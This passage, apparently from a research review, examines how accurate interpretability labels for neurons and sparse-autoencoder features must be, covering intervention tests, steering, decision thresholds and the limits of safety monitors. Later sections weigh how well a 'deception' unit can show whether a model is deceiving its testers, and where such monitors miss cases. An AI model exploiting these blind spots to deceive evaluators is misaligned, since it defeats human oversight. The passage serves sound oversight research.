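On ordinary inputs, the four networks behave identically and both units match the concept 100 percent of the time, so no agreement score can distinguish the networks. Switching off unit 1 has no effect in the second network, which never uses it, or in the fourth, where unit 2 serves as a backup. Switching unit 1 on when the concept is absent distinguishes these two networks. If switching a unit off has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Researchers also need to switch units on and test them in groups.

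Huang and colleagues' tests on groups of neurons partly answer the redundancy objection. If GPT-4's labels had identified neurons that the network uses together, replacing a large group of them should have had more effect than replacing a random group of the same size, but on most tasks it didn't. Redundancy could explain why replacing a single neuron had no effect, but not why the labels were no better than chance at finding useful groups. Some of the redundant neurons may be in other layers, though, since neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers changed several consecutive layers together.

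SAE features may overlap in a similar way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines steering, or changing a feature's activation to push the output towards a concept. Features with directions similar to that of the feature that best detects a behaviour tended to steer about equally well. Choosing features only by how strongly their activations correlated with the behaviour gave worse steering than was possible.

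### Do high scores predict large effects?

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of what the four networks illustrate. With ordinary inputs, we can observe the output only for the combinations of activations that those inputs produce. An intervention can create a combination that they never produce, such as unit 1 on and unit 2 off. Without further assumptions about the network, the observations are compatible with the intervention having an effect of any size in either direction.

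Someone who has the model itself can calculate the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying the planned change in activation by the gradient, and averaging over prompts, gives an estimate of the effect:

estimated effect = average of (change in activation × gradient).

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with one from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relationship between a feature's activation and the output. They tested four combinations of language model and SAE on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting two-digit numbers. They then set individual features to zero to check the estimates. Among features that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent.

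The probe's figure is so low partly because predictions of no effect counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens. It also exaggerated the size of effects. For steering, its estimates were typically 22 to 36 times as large as the gradient's, and the actual effects of small steering changes closely matched the gradient's estimates. The gradient was also unreliable for very large changes, at five times a feature's highest recorded activation.

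In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked 39 features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's output. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd, which had been making the correct answer less likely, raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

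How often a unit matches its concept doesn't determine how much the network relies on it. Suppose one neuron is active on 60 percent of buffet images and a second neuron on the other 40 percent, and the network answers "buffet" if either is active. Without the first neuron, the network would miss 60 percent of buffet images. A third neuron might be active on 99 percent of buffet images, but if the next layer multiplies its activation by zero, removing it would change nothing.

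### Labels for what a unit does to the output

A unit can also affect the output in a way that its label doesn't describe. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Increasing its activation makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which we couldn't infer from either fact alone.

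Two methods label a feature by its effect on the model's output. One calculates from the model's weights which tokens the feature promotes. The other increases the feature's activation and records which tokens become more likely. In both, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

They compared these labels with ordinary ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers increase the activation of the feature and of two random features while the model continues prompts such as "I think". A second model reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts it describes, so guessing succeeds 33 percent of the time. The table gives the share of labels that passed, for SAEs trained on the same type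 of layer in two models:

| Source of the label | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 56% | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Tokens that become more likely | 25% | 53% | 6% | 37% |
| Activating texts and both token methods | 63% | 52% | 50% | 37% |

For GPT-2 small, ordinary labels were no better than guessing at identifying a feature's effect on the output. Output-based labels did only slightly better, and the differences in both models could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for one set of Gemma 2 features, where output-based labels passed the output test 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for ordinary labels. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

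Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one based on the texts that activate the feature and one based on the tokens it promotes. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. For the other 46 percent, the label based on promoted tokens was either more general or described a different aspect of the same feature.

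In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, scoring what activates each feature separately from how it affects the output. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. Its output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when the feature's activation increases. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few features scored high on both.

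One early feature has an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score close to zero. Increasing its activation moderately has no obvious effect, and increasing it greatly makes the model repeat the word "school". Arad and colleagues interpret this as the model continuing as if it had just read "primary". The feature therefore affects the output, but not by making the model write the word in its label. A later feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and increasing its activation makes the model write about hair. The label "hair" describes this effect well but would probably agree poorly with the feature's activations.

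Choosing features by their output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, scores rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to previously published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their method beat those scores even without feature selection, so selection accounts for only part of the gain.

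### Features that match no word

Some features affect the model without promoting any recognisable group of words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for such features by examining weights instead of activations. They calculated which tokens each feature responds to and promotes, and how it affects attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text.

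Liu and Deng called a feature "semantic" if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24 to 26 percent of features per layer met this standard in two Gemma 2 models. The percentage depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median values of one layer, so the other features may still have a describable meaning.

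To check that these calculations predict real effects, they set each semantic feature to zero on the prompts that activated it most. They compared it with a non-semantic feature active at the same layer and position. The semantic feature had the larger effect on the chosen output token in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

Other features seemed to specialise in directing attention. Removing one typically changed the attention pattern it was thought to control at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature did, and often far more. In the Gemma models, non-semantic features tended to have stronger links to attention than semantic ones. An assessor who dismissed every feature with a poor word label could therefore miss some that determine which parts of a text the model uses.

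### Changing the picture instead of the neuron

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, propose to test labels for image neurons by intervention, but what they change is the input. Their method has three steps:

1. Select neurons whose highest activations stand out clearly from their usual level, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. Sort the images into groups and use an image-and-text model to suggest labels for each group.
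3. Generate new images from each label and measure how many of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary images do.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the first two steps produced the candidate labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26 percent of the images generated for the first label activated the neuron, compared with 98 percent for the second. On ResNet-50, an average of 86 percent of generated images activated the neuron for labels from the full method, compared with 58 percent for labels from its best competitor, CLIP-Dissect. This comparison favours the full method because its third step scores the labels and discards those below average. Without that step, the method still averaged 73 percent.

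This is a good test of coactivation. A neuron that is active on nearly everything can't pass, since only 1 percent of ordinary images exceed the threshold. But the test never changes the neuron, so even a rate of 86 percent doesn't show that the network uses it.

In a few examples, Ji and colleagues separately test whether the network uses the concept a neuron tracks. One ResNet-50 neuron responds mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mostly for cats and related animals. Freiesleben asks for this kind of evidence, but the result doesn't meet his challenge to show a network in which removing such units destroys the concept's role altogether.

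### Can a description identify an activation without explaining it?

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe a layer's whole activation in sentences instead of labelling its units one by one. One copy of the language model turns the activation h into a short English text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards texts that make ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

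1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.6 means that the rebuilt activations account for 60 percent of the variation in the originals. It doesn't mean that 60 percent of the statements in the text are true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can score well even if it is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words on which the activation occurs, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains the activation as a decision by the model to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the explanation wouldn't lower the score, and a false explanation with a similar effect on the rebuilt activation would score just as well.

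They contrast this with an earlier Anthropic experiment that asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers had found a feature that seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed it and activated a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This test could have shown that the Texas feature played no part in the answer.

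There is some evidence that accurate descriptions help to rebuild an activation. When the Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim tended to increase the error more than removing a false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this experiment tested only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing, such as softening bad news. The rate of invented details also didn't fall as training continued.

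The same system allows a more direct test. A researcher can edit one claim in a description, convert both versions into activations and add the difference to the model's activation. The Anthropic researchers did this when a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". After they changed the word to "mouse", Claude ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

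Such a test works best when the claim predicts a specific behaviour. A description might instead claim that a model believes someone is testing it. The Anthropic researchers made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards and away from this supposed belief, and their measure of the belief changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way.

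## How accurate must a mapping be for the use made of it?

Researchers have no agreed threshold for deciding whether 60 percent agreement between a neuron and its label is good enough. Network Dissection accepted an IoU of 0.04, while the team that studied the buffet neuron wanted a neuron to be active on at least 80 percent of target images. Barez and colleagues call for standardised evaluation and propose judging interpretability research on five dimensions instead of a single score. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a position paper on the explanations language models write for decisions, proposes standard reporting requirements but no universal threshold.

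Any fixed threshold also makes small differences look decisive. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, used artificial data with known true features and counted a feature as "recovered" if a learned direction was close enough to the true one. They compared three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. At the standard threshold, 55 percent of the features were recovered in some runs but not others, yet the average closeness of the match varied by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

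We can derive a separate accuracy threshold for each use by comparing the benefit of a correct detection with the harm of a wrong one.

### When is a detection worth acting on?

Suppose someone plans to act whenever a unit is active, for example by having a person check the input. Compared with doing nothing, acting on a correct detection gains B and acting on a wrong one costs C. If p is the unit's positive predictive value, the average result per detection is

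p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C).

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20 percent. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. With B = 4 and C = 1, the formula gives 1 / 5, or 20 percent.

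| Cost of a wrong action, compared with the gain from a right one | Positive predictive value at which acting breaks even |
|---|---|
| a quarter | 20% |
| equal | 50% |
| one and a half times | 60% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

A positive predictive value of 60 percent is enough if the benefit of a right action is at least two-thirds of the harm from a wrong one. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the unit needs a positive predictive value of 99 percent.

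The formula requires the positive predictive value on the inputs where people will use the unit. A sensitivity of 60 percent can't replace it, because a unit with that sensitivity can have a positive predictive value of 3 percent when the concept is rare. The low end of the confidence interval is also safer to use than the point estimate. If 12 of 20 detections were correct, the interval starts at 39 percent. At that value, acting on a detection is justified only if a wrong action does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

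It takes many examples to establish that a unit's detections are almost always correct. A unit that is right in 99 percent of its detections would make 299 in a row without an error slightly less than 5 percent of the time. It therefore takes 299 correct detections in a row to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a unit is right more than 99 percent of the time. For 99.9 percent, it takes 2,995.

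A mapping's usefulness also depends on how often the concept appears when the neuron is inactive. Among the 100 images in the earlier example, the simulated neuron is active on three of the five buffets and on two other images. Two of the 95 images that leave it inactive, or 2.1 percent, also show a buffet. If finding a buffet is worth more than about 46 needless checks, the inactive images are worth checking too, and the neuron saves no work. If an image must have more than a 60 percent chance of showing a buffet to be worth checking, no image is worth checking. The neuron is useful only when that threshold is between 2.1 and 60 percent.

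The paper on medical tests combines hits and false alarms in a single figure:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of inputs and t is the break-even point. At t = 20 percent, the simulated neuron has a net benefit of 0.03 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.025. This is as good as finding 2.5 buffets per 100 images without a wasted check. Checking every image has a net benefit of 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.25 = −0.19, which is worse than checking none.

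### Explanations with several links

Many explanations depend on more than one label. To explain how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher might need one unit for Dallas, one for Texas and one for capitals. The explanation fails if any label is wrong for that prompt. If each is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent of the time.

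| Number of links | Chance that all hold, at 60 percent each | Accuracy each link needs for a 90 percent chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 22% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 8% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.0% |

These figures assume that the labels fail independently. If three labels with 60 percent accuracy always failed on the same prompts, the explanation would hold 60 percent of the time. If their failures were spread across different prompts, it might never hold, because at least one label could be wrong on every prompt. At 99 percent accuracy, the overlap between failures matters much less. Even if ten such labels all failed on different prompts, the failures would affect only 10 percent of prompts.

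The calculation also treats each link as either right or wrong, but errors inside a network can grow or fade as later layers process them. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measured this in Llama-3-8B by replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while those at layers 24 to 30 grew little or not at all. The model's top prediction for the next token matched the original model's less than 1 percent of the time when layer 4's activations were replaced, compared with 67 percent for layer 30.

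Part of the loss may come from the test, which kept only the 64 strongest features even for SAEs trained with a different rule. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small, but the Llama results suggest that an inaccurate account of an early layer can do more damage than an equally inaccurate account of a late one.

### Suggesting hypotheses

A label can be quite inaccurate and still be a good starting point for research. If following up a wrong lead wastes an hour and following up a right one saves eight, then following up leads saves time on average as long as more than 1 in 9 (11 percent) are right. A label with a positive predictive value of 60 percent would be more than accurate enough.

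Researchers may mistakenly report a hypothesis as a finding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports, often because a common verb can suggest cause and effect. The paper attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and doesn't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

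### Comparing networks

A comparison between two networks can be correct even when many labels are wrong, if the error rates are similar in both. Suppose a labelling method finds 200 animal detectors in one network and 100 in another. If 60 percent of the labels are right in each, the true numbers are 120 and 60, and the first network still has twice as many. But if 30 percent are right in the first network and 80 percent in the second, the true numbers are 60 and 80, and the second network has more.

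When comparing two networks, checking that the method works equally well on both matters more than reaching a particular accuracy. Network Dissection, for example, lacks labels for many animal species, so using it to compare a network that recognises places with one that recognises animals would partly measure which labels it has.

### Finding and repairing faults

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to use interpretability to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms and predict problems before they occur. They argue that this requires falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. The claim "This neuron is active on 60 percent of buffet images" can meet the first two conditions if the researcher names the images and the activation threshold. To be usefully predictive, it would also have to specify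 which buffet images the neuron misses.

A mapping that holds 60 percent of the time is often accurate enough for finding faults, because someone can confirm each suspected fault before acting on it. If a label suggests that a chest X-ray network relies on hospital markings, a researcher can remove the markings from some images and see whether the diagnosis changes. A wrong label then wastes only one experiment. But finding no fault is weak evidence that none exists, because a unit with 60 percent sensitivity misses four in ten cases of its concept.

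Repairing a network requires a more accurate mapping. Suppose a developer switches off a unit to remove an unwanted concept. If the unit's positive predictive value is 60 percent, 40 percent of the activations removed occur on inputs without the concept. If the value is 3 percent because the concept is rare, 97 percent do. The developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether those other activations matter, so they would need to measure the side effects directly.

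### Monitoring

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when a monitor checks many inputs. Suppose a company uses a unit to look for fraud in a million conversations a day, and 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. With the rates from the earlier rare-concept example (a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent), the unit raises 600 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones a day. Having a person review every alarm would be worthwhile only if catching one fraud was worth more than 33 wasted reviews.

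The same unit could work well as a first filter for a check that takes more computation, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. The second model would read only 2 percent of conversations. If it recognised 95 percent of the frauds it read and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other conversations it read, human reviewers would get about 570 real cases and 200 false alarms. Improving the second model would not help catch the other 400 frauds, because the filter would not pass them on.

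This is also an argument for using labelled units as one safeguard among several, even if one doubts that interpretability, or any other current method, will ever be highly reliable for very capable AI systems. If three safeguards each miss 40 percent of cases independently, together they miss only 6.4 percent, because a single alarm is enough to catch a case. A chain of explanations, by contrast, needs every step to be correct. Adding safeguards also raises the false alarm rate, from 2 percent for one to about 6 percent for three.

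The benefit disappears if all three safeguards miss the same cases. A weak monitor that makes different errors from the existing monitors can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same errors.

### Safety assurance

Someone who wants to show that a model is safe usually relies on a unit staying inactive. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is deceiving its testers, and a "deception" unit with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the fraud unit stays inactive. This multiplies the odds of deception by 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, which lowers the chance from 10 percent to 4.3 percent. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would require a sensitivity of about 99.1 percent.

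Repeating the test helps only if the unit's misses are independent. If the label doesn't cover a particular kind of deception, the unit may stay inactive in ten out of ten tests. Such high sensitivity is also hard to establish. Showing that it is above 99 percent would take 299 confirmed examples of deception, all detected, and they would have to resemble the deception the assessor is worried about.

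### How much of a model must an explanation cover?

The best-known proposal for a high passing mark comes from an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One participant, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested that "99% reliability is about the right threshold for large models", calling the estimate "napkin math". The figure isn't an agreement rate between units and labels. It concerns how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. To measure this for one part of a model, researchers replace that part's output with what the explanation predicts and calculate

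share explained = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L).

L is the model's normal loss, L₁ is its loss with the predicted output, and L₀ is its loss when the part always produces its average output.

Greenblatt set such a high figure because the aim is to explain what separates GPT-4 from the much weaker GPT-2 small. Using simple word statistics as the baseline, Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance on web text would do no better than the older GPT-3.5. One that covered 90 percent might account only for abilities that pose no danger. Another participant, who writes as Buck, thought explanations might need "many nines of reliability".

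Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was not convinced that a standard near 99 percent was necessary. Nanda expected models to be mostly simple rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, which would make 99 percent very hard to reach. Nanda also thought that most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places, so explaining those might be enough. But Nanda expected one ambitious plan, listing every feature in a model to rule out deception, to require about 99.9 percent.

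The best explanation Nanda could offer at the time was for a part of GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to copy earlier words, and it covered 77 percent of that part's effect. A more specific version covered 30 to 40 percent. A label that agrees with its unit 60 percent of the time may cover much less. For Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 labels, which had an average correlation of 0.38 with their neurons, the comparable figure was 7 percent.

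Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry’s Koan* (2025) that researchers can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and should choose that scale deliberately. Counting sequences of three or four words accounts for nearly all the improvement that training brings to a large Llama model, but few people would call this an explanation of Llama. A complete explanation, however, would have to include every accident of training. Some imprecision is unavoidable because the data are noisy and limited, training involves random choices, and networks can only approximate many mathematical functions. Networks can also memorise individual examples with spare capacity, and an explanation that covered each one would be unmanageable.

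Vaintrob suggests repeating an experiment on weaker versions of the same model, such as copies saved earlier in training, so that researchers can report the level of performance at which their finding holds.

A 60 percent mapping may be acceptable if the other 40 percent is noise or detail that doesn't matter for the purpose, but not if the exceptions follow a pattern that the label leaves out. The "days of the week" neuron in GPT-2 XL failed to respond to days only when they didn't follow "on", so its errors were a reason to improve the label. Anyone reporting 60 percent should therefore check whether the errors follow a pattern.

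Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone can compress a model of several terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that if a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation also has to omit unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

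The argument about size is a good reason not to expect a list of labels to explain a whole model. It has less force against a monitor for a single concept, because the monitor doesn't have to describe anything else. The argument about unusual cases applies to both. If a label holds for 60 percent of examples, and those are the ordinary ones, the monitor may fail in the unusual cases people installed it to catch.

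*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines how well an explanation fits a model but sets no minimum. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's real ones on a stated range of inputs. Producing the same answers isn't enough, because a different method can lead to the same answer. A label for one neuron predicts a single number in a single layer, so even a perfect match would be only a small part of a faithful explanation. A 60 percent match would be an imperfect part, and that figure would apply only to the kind of inputs tested.

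### Proposed standards

Several proposals from 2026 would turn such ideas into requirements. In June, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a way to certify that an SAE preserves what a model needs to predict text. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss:

limit = loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + (largest possible change × share of inputs that need a feature not seen before) + a margin for sampling error.

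The certificate counts as informative if this limit is lower than the loss from guessing every token at random, which is about 17 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would stay above 17 bits no matter how many texts were tested. At layer 30, it fell to 7.9 bits with 10,000 texts, or 13.7 bits in a more cautious version. The model's actual loss was 5.3 bits.

Doing better than random guessing is a low standard, and the certificate doesn't test the labels. Swapping the labels of every feature in the SAE wouldn't change the result, so the certificate can't be used to judge a 60 percent mapping. A failed certificate would still be relevant, because even accurate labels would then describe a reconstruction that may have lost much of what the model uses.

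*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes a test for explanations that companies might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A company would list all the reasonable ways to do the analysis and could file a conclusion only if at least 80, 90 or 95 percent of them led to it, depending on the tolerance chosen.

Mahale tried this on a standard task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a result, 41 percent attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and 28 percent, the next largest group, attributed it to late layers. Much of the disagreement came from how many connections each analysis selected. Pairs of analyses that selected the same number disagreed about 27 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for all pairs. The study covers only one small model and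 one task.

Mahale also compared the sets of connections by checking which examples each got right. On average, two sets agreed on 60 percent of examples, but this was barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Applied to a neuron, Mahale's rule would concern how many analyses reach the same conclusion, not how often the neuron is active on buffet images. If 60 percent of analyses labeled the neuron "buffet", the label would fail even at the loosest tolerance. But the statement "this neuron is active on about 60 percent of buffet images" could pass if nearly every analysis confirmed it. It could still be false, because all the analyses could share the same mistake.

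Other proposals concern what researchers report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that they publish their thresholds, datasets and code, include negative controls, and first test their methods on networks whose workings they know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends giving a range of plausible explanations and a measure of how poorly the best one fits. A 60 percent mapping could meet both sets of recommendations if the report described the 40 percent of cases in which it fails.

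The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues matches the evidence to the claim. Besides the requirements for describing a feature, it sets out what three further kinds of claim would need:

| Claim | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence | What a 60 percent agreement rate lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | It works on new data and the study compares it with a relevant alternative | It also works on other kinds of data, its probabilities are accurate, and the study rules out confounding | A comparison with a simple classifier trained on the same examples |
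| The feature plays a role in the model's computation | Changing it has the predicted effect | The study also rules out reconstruction errors and other pathways | Any test that changes the feature |
| The feature can control behaviour | Changing it improves performance on a task, and the study checks for side effects | It does well against alternatives chosen with equal care, and the effect is robust and lasting | A measure of the benefit and the side effects |

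Even an agreement rate of 99 percent wouldn't fill the gaps in the last column. A successful intervention can also mislead, because changing an activation may produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A feature that matches its concept only 60 percent of the time might still control behaviour well, and for that purpose its effects matter more than its agreement rate.
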